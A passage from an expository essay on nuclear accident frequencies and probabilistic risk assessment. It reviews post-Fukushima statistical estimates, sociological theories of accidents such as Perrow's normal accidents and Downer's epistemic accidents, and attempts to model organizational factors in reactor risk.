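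The meltdown counts don't test the lowest calculated frequencies, which are for two designs that had no reactors in operation by 2011. According to WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, the French manufacturer Areva claimed one core-damage incident in 1.6 million years for its EPR reactor, and Westinghouse claimed about one in two million years for its AP1000.

### The studies that followed Fukushima

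A month after the Fukushima accident, Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, told the U.S. Senate that he and a colleague had found partial core melts to be far more frequent than the NRC considers safe (*Review of the Nuclear Emergency in Japan*, 2011). The NRC's goal is no more than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* reported that Cochran's rate implied one accident every three years among the 439 reactors then running, or about one per 1,300 reactor-years.

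This rate would have produced about five more melts by late 2026, but none occurred. If the rate were right, the chance of that would be under 2 percent, even allowing for one tsunami having caused three of the earlier melts. Some of the accidents on such lists happened in reactor types no longer in commercial use, so the long count describes the history of nuclear power better than the present fleet.

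Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted only accidents at level 7, the highest on the international severity scale. These involved one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. SciTechDaily summarized the result as one such accident every 10 to 20 years, 200 times more often than earlier estimates. For 440 reactors, that is one per 4,400 to 8,800 reactor-years, so the earlier estimate must have been around one per million. The NRC's goal for accidents with significant releases is higher than that estimate, at one per 100,000 reactor-years, and the rate in the paper is 11 to 23 times the goal.

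Lelieveld and his colleagues then used an atmospheric model to estimate where the fallout would go. They estimated that each square meter of Western Europe had about a 2 percent chance per year of contamination above 40 kilobecquerels, and that one meltdown there would affect 28 million people on average. The atmospheric model adds information about who would be affected, but the 2 percent figure depends directly on the count of four melted cores.

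The economists Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) objected to the Poisson formula itself in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, which *Safety Science* published in 2014. They argued that accidents are not independent, and used a model in which the underlying rate changes gradually over time and recent years count for more. Their list included old accidents, such as a 1967 fuel melt at Chapelcross in Scotland, and accidents that released nothing outside the reactor unit. They found that Fukushima raised the risk of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten. A simple count would have risen by less than 40 percent, from eight melts to 11. The large jump is partly a result of the model's design, because its estimate falls during quiet decades and rises sharply after an accident. The model is therefore better suited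 to showing how the risk changed than to estimating its level.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, relied on lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or a little more than one a decade for the world's reactors. No core has melted in the ten years since, and there would be about a one in three chance of that at their estimated rate.

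To get around the shortage of meltdowns, Sovacool and two risk researchers in Zurich studied costly accidents and incidents of all kinds, more than 200 in the final version of the study (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette 2016, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*). They aimed to learn the shape of the distribution from the many small events and extend it to the few large ones. An earlier version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), reports that the yearly rate of accidents per plant dropped markedly after Chernobyl, but that the costs of the accidents that still happened followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.55. On such a curve, an accident ten times as expensive is only about 3.5 times as rare, and the average cost has no upper limit.

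From this, they calculated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 12 years, Chernobyl within 27 years and Fukushima within 50 years. A 50 percent chance in 12 years means one accident every 17 years on average. For some 430 reactors, that is about one in 7,500 reactor-years, close to the one in 7,000 from simply counting the three accidents. The larger dataset therefore changes the estimated frequency of major accidents little, but it adds a good deal of information about their cost.

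The physicist Raju (2016) made the strongest statistical claim. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, he used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs in light of new evidence, and concluded that the accident record rules out the industry's analyses at a very high confidence level. He found that no reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied by period or region would change this conclusion.

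In a simplified version of the method, suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the accident rate is one in 100,000 per reactor-year and gives a 1 percent chance to one in 5,000. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years are about 500 times more likely at the higher rate, so this person should now be about 84 percent sure of it. If the lower rate had been one in 20,000, the accidents would be only seven times more likely at the higher rate, and the 1 percent should rise to about 7 percent. Raju's confidence is therefore justified against very low figures, but much less so against the 1975 figure.

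Raju added that the debate over nuclear liability suggests the industry privately agrees with him. If a Fukushima-sized accident costs $170 billion, the minimum Wheatley and colleagues gave, the expected cost per reactor is $170,000 a year at an annual accident rate of one in a million and $34 million a year at one in 5,000. A company that believed the one-in-a-million rate should not mind paying for its own accidents. But no company could pay $170 billion, so its managers might want legal protection even if they thought such an accident almost impossible.

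### What the planners at Fukushima left out

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid on March 11, 2011. The reactors shut down as planned, and the backup diesel generators started. Then a tsunami about 49 feet high swept over the site, which stood 33 feet above the sea, and flooded the generators and much of the switchgear. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 19 feet.

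A simple fault tree multiplies the probability of losing the grid by the probability of losing the diesel generators. The result is reassuringly low, but it is valid only if no single event can cause both failures. At Fukushima, the earthquake that cut the power lines also caused the tsunami that disabled diesel generators, a common-cause failure.

Planners at Fukushima Daiichi had also not allowed for accidents at several reactors at once. Three of the plant's six reactors were running when the tsunami struck, and all three melted down. If each had an independent chance of one in 20,000 per year, three meltdowns in the same year would happen once in eight trillion years. But if one flood can disable all three, a triple meltdown is about as likely as that flood. The first explosion also made the accidents at neighboring units worse by spreading radioactive debris that kept workers away. Operators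 had to borrow flashlights from nearby homes to read their gauges, and the emergency plans did not mention cooling the cores with seawater.

In *Fukushima* (2011), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Princeton University physicist M. V. Ramana concluded that severe accidents had happened much more often than the models predicted. He also concluded that the models dealt poorly with single events that cause several safety systems to fail, and that catastrophic accidents were inevitable because designers and modelers could not envision every way in which a complex system might fail.

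The counts support the first point for the lower estimates, and the flooded generators are a clear example of the second. Fukushima is weaker evidence for the third, that modelers' imagination is limited, because experts had warned of a large tsunami there. Japanese investigators later found that TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a wave could reach more than 50 feet. The company had not acted on the calculation by the time the tsunami struck. For a regulator who relies on the final number, however, the effect is the same whether modelers failed to imagine an accident sequence or managers set it aside, since the total omits it in both cases.

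### What practitioners say about the counts

Practitioners have several reasons for not treating one in 4,800 as the risk of a present-day reactor.

The count combines very different reactor designs. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet type that no Western country built for commercial use, and it had no full containment. Leaving it out is reasonable if the few hundred reactor-years that its type had run are left out too. This lowers the estimate by less than a third, to two accidents in about 14,000 reactor-years, or one in 7,000, with a range from one in 58,000 to one in 1,900. Excluding Fukushima as an old design is harder, because 23 American reactors had the same kind of containment and their safe years would have to be excluded too.

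Reactors at one site are not independent, so counting Fukushima as three independent meltdowns overstates the evidence. This affects the width of the range more than the estimate. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, and five reactors melted, so the figure to compare with it is one in 2,900. The range should be about as wide as the one for three accidents, which would run from roughly one in 14,000 to one in 1,000. Treating the three Fukushima meltdowns as one event does little for the industry's case, because it does not explain why a plant PRA gave so small a probability to any event that could cause all three.

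Plants have also improved. Charles Pardee, the chief operating officer of Exelon Generation, which ran 17 reactors, told the U.S. Senate hearing that the industry had made extensive upgrades after Three Mile Island, the September 11 attacks and several hurricanes. He said every American plant now had a simulator on which crews could practice for a total loss of power.

The accident counts give this reply some support. Two of the three accidents happened in about the first 4,000 reactor-years, and only one in the roughly 17,000 since Chernobyl. If the rate had never changed, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of at least two of the three falling in that early period. This evidence is suggestive but weak, particularly because the dividing line comes just after an accident. The larger dataset behind *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* also suggests that the rate has fallen. Early operators,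 especially in the Soviet Union, had reason to conceal small accidents, so the true improvement may be larger than the lists show.

One accident in 17,000 reactor-years is consistent with almost any rate between one in 3,000 and one in 670,000 per reactor-year. The recent record is therefore consistent with practitioners' calculations but does not confirm them.

A worldwide average cannot refute the PRA of a single plant, but it can count against the method. If the calculated frequencies are right, multiplying each plant's frequency by its years of operation and adding the results should give about the number of accidents that have happened. At one in 100,000 per year for every plant, the total by 2011 would be 0.15 accidents, and there had been three. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because not every reactor had a PRA. But a gap that large means that some plants' risks were far above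 the figures people quoted for plants in general.

### Disowning Fukushima

The sociologist Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, asked why experts' assurances had remained credible after the accident. His answer was that most accounts of Fukushima explain it in ways that let risk assessors disown it. He sorted the explanations into four groups:

- **Interpretive:** the assessment did not really fail, because the tsunami was larger than the plant's design basis, the set of conditions it had to withstand. The American Nuclear Society said the outcome "could actually be considered a 'success'" given the scale of the disaster.
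- **Relevance:** the failure of one assessment is no reason to doubt others, because the reactor was old or Japanese regulation was lax.
- **Compliance:** the calculation was sound, but people broke the rules.
- **Redemption:** the assessment was wrong, and experts have now corrected it.

Downer accepted that each of the four explanations contains some truth. He compared them to the reaction of an amateur who finds that water boils at 98 degrees Celsius and sensibly suspects the thermometer. Scientists do not drop a good theory at the first contrary result, but they do have to at some point, and he thought the explanations together could put off that point forever.

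He then examined them one by one. Choosing the design basis is part of the assessment, so a wave that exceeds it shows an error in the assessment. Fukushima's reactors were an American design that regulators in several countries had approved and repeatedly re-examined. People in every organization break rules, and no set of rules covers every situation, so assuming obedience in a calculation is an error much like misjudging earthquakes. Correcting the errors that an accident revealed gives no assurance about any that remain hidden.

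The argument that accidents elsewhere are not relevant to one's own reactors has a poor record. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that a meltdown of the Three Mile Island kind was "practically impossible" in the Chernobyl type of reactor. After 1986 Western officials called Chernobyl a Soviet accident, not a nuclear one. The Fukushima accident then happened in a country that outsiders had regarded as a model of competent engineering. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists the usual foreign responses to an accident, starting with "we don't build our reactors that way".

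In *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, an essay on a personal blog, Collins (2022) replied that Downer was holding reactors to a standard that nobody applies to anything else. Collins conceded that cores had melted more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, over 100 times the frequency that designers claim for new reactors. But he argued that somebody had also called every failed bridge or dam safe. The United States has had 1,645 dam failures since 1848, and people respond by building better dams. He asked why learning from an accident should count as evasion only for nuclear accidents.

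The comparison with dams is fair as an argument about whether to keep building reactors. Collins also has a point about harm, since nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, while some dam failures have killed thousands. The comparison is a weaker defense of the calculated frequencies. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail from a long list of failures, without relying on a designer's calculation of one in a million. Downer complained that governments had treated meltdowns as too unlikely to plan for. In the United States, for example, the NRC had guidelines for accidents beyond the design basis but left training in them voluntary. If reactors are like dams, governments should expect some reactors to fail and prepare for it.

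Downer's position has a weakness similar to the one he criticizes. If every correction after an accident is a way of disowning the accident, then no improvement in PRA could ever count in the method's favor, and his view would be as hard to refute with evidence as the one he attacks. His claim that an unforeseen cause can make an estimate wrong by orders of magnitude is also easier to defend for some estimates than others. The 1975 study's estimate differed from the worldwide record by perhaps a factor of three or four, which is within the study's stated uncertainty of a factor of six.

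One way to tell an honest correction from an excuse is to ask what the person making it would concede. Anyone who excludes an accident should also exclude the safe years of similar reactors, as in the calculation without Chernobyl. Anyone who says an upgrade has made plants ten times safer should state the new rate before the next accident and accept that another meltdown would count against it. Few of the explanations that Downer collected meet this test, but critics on his side also rarely say how many years without a meltdown would change their minds.

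Some engineers have since accepted the practical part of his case without giving up the calculations. In *Resilient design in nuclear energy*, Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues (2024) traced the largest release at Fukushima to the failure to vent Unit 2's containment. They recommended that designers assume accidents may happen and plan to limit the damage, with new technology for containing releases and evacuation plans that adapt to events. Owners can take these steps whether a plant's core damage frequency is one in 5,000 or one in a million, but they have much less reason to pay for them if they believe it is one in a million.

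## Case studies of organizations and accidents

In a count of accidents, a meltdown is one event, whatever led to it. Sociologists have more often studied a single accident in detail to find out how the people and organizations involved made it possible. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island did the most to shape their field.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months when, early on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed its steam generators stopped. Workers had been clearing a blocked water filter, and moisture had probably got into the air lines that controlled nearby valves. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, which was routine. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their lines closed, and a tag on the control panel hid a light that would have shown this. A relief valve had also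 opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed, because its indicator light showed only that the electrical signal holding it open had ended.

Reactor water escaped through the relief valve, and emergency pumps came on to replace it. As the pressure fell, the remaining water began to boil, and steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, a tank whose gauge the operators used to judge how full the reactor was. The gauge read high, and the operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill up, so they cut back the emergency pumps. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve and had it blocked off. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation reached the public.

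### Perrow's reading

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory on the Three Mile Island accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999). He traced the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. *Accidents, Normal*, his later summary of the theory, says the plant's staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures put the reactor in a condition its designers had not imagined, and the instruments gave readings that were correct but misleading.

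Perrow argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable in some systems. The first is interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can see. The parts may sit close together or share a support system, or operators may have to infer their condition from indirect signs. His example was the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, whose cargo tank and engine were unrelated on the ship's plans. After the tanker scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, oil seeped from the torn tank into the pump room, warmed up, ran through the seal around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

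The second property is tight coupling. Processes in a tightly coupled system run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, and the only backups are those the designers built in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can stand in for an absent teacher, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so its managers face a dilemma. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only top managers can see the whole plant, while complexity calls for giving authority to the operators close enough to work out what is happening. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, shrink others and redesign the rest.

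He also thought that adding backups could make matters worse. He cited E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had found that the usual remedy for common-cause failures was more equipment, and that the added complexity was itself a source of such failures.

Fault trees miss the connections through which Perrow's accidents spread, because analysts draw the connections that appear on the plans. This criticism is more specific than the complaint that fault trees are incomplete. Practitioners have partly addressed it. Analysts of fires and floods now go through a plant room by room and list the equipment that shares each space, which is how they would find a leak like the tanker's. It is harder to list all the ways a correct reading could mislead a crew.

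Perrow's theory does not predict how often accidents happen. He wrote that the word "normal" described a property of the system and was "not a statement of frequency". But he misdescribed the Reactor Safety Study, saying it had found core melts virtually impossible, when its estimate of their probability was much higher than engineers had expected.

### The practitioners' reading

At Three Mile Island, a routine shutdown led to a small leak, and the operators made it worse. The Reactor Safety Study had ranked this kind of accident high, and Lewis and colleagues had criticized the NRC for neglecting it. Engineers therefore saw the accident as evidence that PRA had worked and the NRC had ignored it. Official inquiries after the accident recommended using PRA more.

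The study's ranking was more accurate than its probability estimate. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. The study's central estimate implied a 2 percent chance of a core melt in that time, and its upper bound implied an 11 percent chance. One accident cannot refute either figure, but it makes the central estimate look low.

Two facts from the official investigation count against Perrow's account. President Carter's commission found that the closed backup valves, which the operators opened after eight minutes, added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The remaining failures, a stuck valve and a misread gauge, form a short sequence that an event tree could represent. The same type of valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency pumps, but the reactor was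 at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the reactor manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident 13 months later. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that such management failures explain the accident well and that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

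The engineers' reading is also incomplete. The 1975 study ranked small leaks and human error as important, but it did not foresee that a well-trained crew would turn off working pumps because of a misleading gauge reading. It dealt mostly with steps that people forget or botch. Practitioners had to learn about this kind of mistaken decision from the accident. The NRC then required instruments that show how close the reactor water is to boiling, and procedures based on symptoms, so that a crew can respond before it has a diagnosis.

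### How complex is complex?

Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow gave no procedure for measuring complexity or coupling. Without one, critics cannot tell in advance which systems normal accident theory covers, and supporters can decide after an accident whether it was "normal".

Downer, who is sympathetic to Perrow, classifies some systems and accidents differently. Perrow's chart places assembly lines among the loosely coupled systems, but Downer's *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) calls them tightly coupled because a failure at one point stops the whole line. Perrow treated the cargo-door failures of the DC-10 airliner as normal accidents, and Downer reclassifies them as failures of a single component. Perrow later wrote that the world had proved less tightly coupled than many people thought, since the computer failures of the year 2000 stayed isolated.

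Downer answers that a normal accident is an ideal type, which can be useful even if people disagree about particular cases. Such a concept can help investigators notice things, but Perrow's policy advice requires more, because a government told to abandon the most complex and tightly coupled technologies needs to know which ones they are. Work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, which Perrow cites, made some progress by measuring complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and the results supported his theory. Refineries are numerous and have accidents often enough for such a test, but reactors have too few accidents.

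### Organizations that rarely fail

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organizations that ran dangerous operations with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In their high-reliability theory, they attributed this record to constant training, learning from small errors and a commitment to safety at every rank. They also described how an organization can avoid Perrow's dilemma. On a carrier, orders normally come from the top, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

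The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal was a hard case for Perrow, because there had been no accidental nuclear explosion and the military had spent heavily on safety. Sagan searched the archives for near misses. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the base fence for an intruder, shot at it, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the takeoff signal instead, and pilots were already moving nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer stopped them.

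In this case a safety device had caused the danger, much as Perrow would expect. Sagan judged that Perrow's theory fit the record better than high-reliability theory did. He also found that the military learned less from its mistakes than high-reliability theory predicts, because units protected their own interests and reported selectively.

The Berkeley researchers replied, fairly, that they had never claimed good organization makes accidents impossible. The record can also support them, since somebody or something stopped each of Sagan's sequences. A near miss is evidence both that a hazard exists and that a barrier worked, and the archives do not show how much weight to give each. For PRA, the more useful result is that both schools hold that a safeguard's failure rate depends on the organization around it, so two plants with identical pumps can have different risks.

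### Windscale and the ideal institution

The British sociologist Brian Wynne reached a similar conclusion by studying a dispute over a possible future accident. In 1977 a judge, Roger Parker, heard 100 days of evidence on a plan to reprocess spent nuclear fuel at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. He recommended approval, and Parliament agreed in 1978.

Wynne's *Rationality and Ritual* criticized the procedure of the Windscale Inquiry for presuming the scope of the debate before it began. Parker, the judge who led the inquiry, broke the dispute into separate questions of fact and decided each on the evidence, as a court would. Many objectors doubted that the company and its regulators would keep their promises over several decades, and this procedure could not address that doubt. Their concern was about institutions, but it looked mistaken or emotional when treated as a claim about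 radiation doses.

Wynne developed the point in later essays, arguing that a risk model contains an unstated and usually idealized description of the people who will run the technology. His best-known example was the herbicide 2,4,5-T, which British government advisers judged safe if workers used it as directed. Farm workers replied that containers arrived without instructions, that protective clothing was often missing, and that they had to spray in whatever weather they got. The advisers might have been right that the chemical was safe when used as directed, but they were wrong to assume that farm workers could use it that way.

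In April 2005, operators at the Windscale plant discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 83,000 liters of dissolved nuclear fuel. The leak had gone unnoticed for about eight months, although instruments had shown signs of it. Investigators found that staff had grown used to alarms and had assumed that a modern plant would not leak. The concrete cell around the pipe contained the liquid, and nobody was hurt. A fault tree that gave the instruments a low failure rate would have been roughly right about them but would have underestimated how long a leak could last.

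Downer quotes Wynne's finding that experts in every well-studied technology were "operating with far greater levels of ambiguity" than their image as rule-followers suggests, even when the technology was working normally. People depart from the rules to cut corners, but also to rescue a plant, as the crew did in the Browns Ferry fire. Wynne's argument therefore does not show whether the risk estimate should be raised or lowered.

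### Vigilance that fades

William Freudenburg, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized risk analysts in *Perceived risk, real risk* (1988) for using social scientists to explain risks to the public but not to calculate them, which he said led to errors in the calculations. In *Nothing Recedes Like Success* (1992), he traced the errors to analysts' assumption that organizations would work as planned, which he called a best-case assumption that holds for very few organizations. He did not accuse analysts of bias and thought most of them tried to err on the side of caution.

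Some of his mechanisms concern information. He supposed a correlation of 0.7 between what a supervisor knows about a problem and what the subordinate knows. Two steps up the hierarchy the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and after seven steps it is 0.08. The 0.7 is invented, so the result is only an illustration, but its direction agrees with the inquiry into the space shuttle Challenger, in which senior managers said they had never heard the engineers' warnings about cold weather. Bad news may fade even faster, because people dislike delivering it.

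A task can also go undone because no department is responsible for it. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The airline's navigation section had corrected the coordinates in the flight computer, but it was nobody's job to tell the pilot.

The atrophy of vigilance, as Freudenburg called it, is the mechanism that matters most for PRA. When safety spending works, nothing visible happens, so managers under pressure to save money see a department that seems to do nothing. They cut its budget until an accident shows that they have cut too far, then restore it, and the cycle starts again.

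His main example was the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, which struck a charted and lighted reef in Alaska in March 1989. More than 8,000 tankers had used the port over a dozen years without a disaster. In that time the oil companies' pipeline consortium had disbanded its emergency response team, and the Coast Guard had cut its local radar staff from 60 to 36 and reduced the radar's power. The clean record was weaker evidence of safety than they took it to be. If the chance of a disaster had been one in 8,000 per voyage, there would still have been more than a one in three chance of 8,000 safe voyages. If each safe year also led to cuts, the chance of a disaster per voyage was rising as the safe record grew longer. Most PRAs use constant failure rates, which cannot represent such a rise.

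Freudenburg also described a bias in how risk estimates get corrected. A large company can hire specialists to find errors that make its risk look too high, but few citizens' groups can afford a scientist to find errors that make it look too low. As a result, more of the errors that overstate risk get corrected, even if every analyst is honest. The same bias may have affected TVA's recalculation of the risk at Watts Bar.

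The nuclear industry only partly fits his theory of fading vigilance. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares them with each other, and unplanned shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades. The owners knew that an accident at one plant could close all the others. But the hole in the vessel lid at Davis-Besse grew during those same years, so the industry's overall improvement did not protect every plant.

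### Reasonable beliefs that turn out wrong

Perrow, Wynne and Freudenburg all described people or organizations falling short of a plan. Downer added accidents in which everybody follows the plan but the engineering knowledge behind it is wrong, which he called epistemic accidents.

His example was Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore off the Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Boeing had designed the skin to prevent this. Straps divided it into ten-inch squares and were supposed to redirect any crack so that one panel would flap open and release the pressure gently. Engineers allowed for tears up to 40 inches long, their estimate of the damage a broken engine blade might do.

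Boeing had tested these beliefs. It dropped 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as predicted. It also pressurized and released another section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the airplane's design life, without producing a major crack. But that section was new, properly glued, and tested in a dry laboratory. The Aloha airplane was 19 years old, its panels had come unglued, and salt water had got between them. Tiny cracks had formed around a whole row of rivets, and they joined so quickly that the straps had no effect.

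Downer compared such accidents with Perrow's:

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | An unforeseen combination of small failures | A reasonable belief that was false |
| Most likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Could the same accident happen again? | Hardly ever | Probably, until engineers understand it |
| What engineers learn | Little | A great deal |

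In PRA terms, a false belief acts as a common cause of failure. All the straps on the 737 depended on the same theory of how cracks grow, so multiplying their individual failure rates would have produced a meaningless number. Reactors of the same design likewise depend on the same beliefs as well as the same parts.

The Aloha accident may have been foreseeable. The official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance program, while the airline said it had complied with all the rules. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but did not mention it. The line between the two kinds of accident is also blurred. Downer was right that Three Mile Island taught engineers nothing new about valves or warning lights. But it did teach them that a full pressurizer does not mean a full reactor. Until then, engineers had reasonably believed that it did.

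In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer extended the argument to other dangerous technologies. He argues that airliners are extremely reliable, although no test or calculation could have shown in advance that they would be. Manufacturers achieved this by changing designs slowly and learning from decades of crashes. Reactor builders cannot learn that way, because there are too few reactors and the consequences of an accident are too severe. If he is right, aviation's good record is no reason to trust a reactor's calculated accident frequency, especially for new types of reactor.

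### Accidents without a comparison group

All these studies show how an accident can happen. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a gauge can mislead a trained crew or that a correction can fail to reach a pilot, and an analyst who has left out that mechanism should add it. But a single case cannot show how often the mechanism leads to an accident.

Perrow wrote that investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident blame A and B, but nobody investigates the plants that had both and no accident. Suppose that researchers studied ten accidents and found recent maintenance cuts at nine of the plants. The case studies alone would not show how much higher the accident rate was at plants with cuts, because that depends on how common cuts were across all plants. If 30 percent of all plants had made such cuts, the accident rate at those plants would be 21 times the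 rate elsewhere. If 80 percent had, it would be only 2.25 times as high.

High-reliability research has the opposite problem, since it starts from organizations with good records and does not count the others that trained just as hard and had accidents. Sagan's study is stronger because he looked at one system over many years and compared two theories. Even so, he could not say how many near misses a better or worse organization would have had.

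### Putting managers into the model

Some practitioners accepted the criticism and tried to add organizational factors to PRA. To do so, they needed to quantify each link between how a plant is managed and the failure of a particular pump.

The work process analysis model, which Keith Davoudian, Jya-Syin Wu and George Apostolakis published in 1994, builds the chain through routine work:

1. The analyst charts how a job such as a repair gets done, from the first report through planning, scheduling, the repair itself, testing and return to service.
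2. Specialists judge how much each step depends on factors such as communication, training and the way managers set priorities.
3. Interviews and surveys produce a rating of the plant on each factor.
4. The analyst takes from the existing PRA the combinations of failures that contribute most to core damage, and marks those in which the same work process could have caused several of the failures.
5. For these combinations, the analyst replaces the independent probabilities with higher, linked ones. The worse the ratings, the stronger the link.

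The third and fifth steps use judgment much as SLIM-MAUD does for operators, with the same dependence on reference points.

The SAM framework, which Dean Murphy and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell published in 1996, has three levels: the physical system, the actions of the people who run it, and management. Its basic formula is P(F | M) = Σ P(F | A) × P(A | M), where M is the way the plant is managed, A is each action a worker might take, and F is a failure. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 times after a careful repair and once in 100 after a hurried one. If managers leave enough time and only 5 percent of repairs are hurried, the valve fails about 1.5 times in 1,000. If schedule pressure makes half of them hurried, it fails 5.5 times in 1,000. The framework also covers the reasons workers hurry. They may be responding rationally to a bonus, following a bad rule, acting on limited information or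 simply slipping, and each cause calls for a different remedy.

Ali Mosleh and colleagues at the University of Maryland later split a component's failure rate into an inherent part, λ₀, and a part due to the organization, so that λ = λ₀ × (1 + ω), where ω is the organization's part as a fraction of λ₀. Zahra Mohaghegh and Mosleh then combined fault trees with networks of causes and with simulations in which conditions change over time. Such a model can include Freudenburg's cycle, in which a quiet period leads to cuts and the cuts lead to more failures.

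### One weakness, several failures

A hypothetical plant shows why these links matter. A fault stops its normal cooling once in ten years. Two backup pumps can take over, and each fails once in 100 demands. One pump failure in 20 has a cause that disables both pumps. If both fail, the crew can start a last emergency measure, but it fails to do so one time in 20. Suppose managers cut maintenance and training, so that ω = 2 and every rate triples.

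| | Well-run plant | Badly run plant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fault, per year | 1 in 10 | 3 in 10 |
| One pump fails | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Both pumps fail | 6 in 10,000 | 24 in 10,000 |
| Crew fails to act | 1 in 20 | 3 in 20 |
| Core damage, per year | 3 in a million | 108 in a million |

(The chance that both pumps fail is the shared part, 0.01 × 0.05, plus the independent part, 0.01 × 0.01.)

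The frequency of core damage rises 36-fold, and the badly run plant fails the NRC's benchmark of one in 10,000. If the pumps had failed independently, the frequency would have risen 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The rise is smaller because the shared part of the pump failures only triples.

Practitioners often say that the failure data already include organizational failings, as the NRC's analysts said of latent errors. If one plant in ten in the example is badly run, the average core damage frequency is 13.5 in a million. An analyst using industry-wide records sees only average rates, each 1.2 times the well-run figure, and combining them gives 5.4 in a million. The data do reflect the bad management, but the calculation does not account for it affecting everything at the same plant at the same time. The result is 2.5 times too low for the average plant and 20 times too low for a badly run one.

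Using each plant's own records helps in principle, but the records can contain too few tests to reliably distinguish a badly run plant from a well-run one. A plant that tests two pumps monthly collects 72 results in three years. In that time, a badly run plant would expect about two failures and a well-run one fewer than one, but the badly run plant would have a better than one in three chance of recording no more than one.

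These results depend on the assumed tripling, and real models are also weakest where they rely on such assumptions. Nobody has measured both management quality and failure rates at a large set of plants, so analysts have to ask specialists how much a poor management rating should raise a failure probability. Such a model can show that a shared weakness matters more than separate ones and where it would do the most harm, but it cannot yet establish with much confidence that a given plant's risk is 36 times higher.

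### What regulators adopted

The NRC paid for some of the early research, including work at Brookhaven on measuring organizational factors, but did not make the results part of PRA. In 1998 the commissioners decided not to develop a direct assessment of plant managers and chose to judge management by the results seen in inspections. The industry had long argued that the agency should regulate safety and leave management to the owners. The PRA standard that the NRC endorses does not require a model of the organization.

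Davis-Besse changed NRC inspections more than it changed risk calculations. From 2006, when inspectors found violations, they looked for signs of a weak safety culture behind them, such as a failure to act on known problems. In 2011 the agency issued an unenforceable policy statement describing the safety culture it expects from plant owners. Other governments have sponsored causal models, as the Dutch transport ministry did for aviation, but no nuclear regulator is known to require one in licensing.

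Apostolakis, who had helped create the work process model, wrote in 2004 that risk assessments did not handle safety culture, design errors, or the crew's mistakes during accidents well. He defended PRA by arguing that regulators should use it to inform a decision and never as the only basis for one. He served as an NRC commissioner from 2010 to 2014. Inspectors' findings about a plant's safety culture still do not enter its calculated core damage frequency.

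## Philosophical arguments about hidden value judgments

Philosophical critics argue that PRAs contain hidden value judgments, an objection that would hold even if every probability were correct. Before analysts can report that a reactor is safer than a coal plant, or safe enough to run, someone has to decide which harms to count, how to add them up, whether to assume higher or lower risk where data are missing, and how much harm to tolerate. The critics say that PRAs present the results of these decisions as measurements.

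Critics can object to an analyst's value judgment on two grounds. It may push the result in one direction without the reader's knowledge, in which case the result is biased. Or it may be one of several reasonable choices, in which case the analyst only has to state it. Critics have often shown only that the analyst made a choice, then claimed that the result was biased.

### One large accident or many small ones

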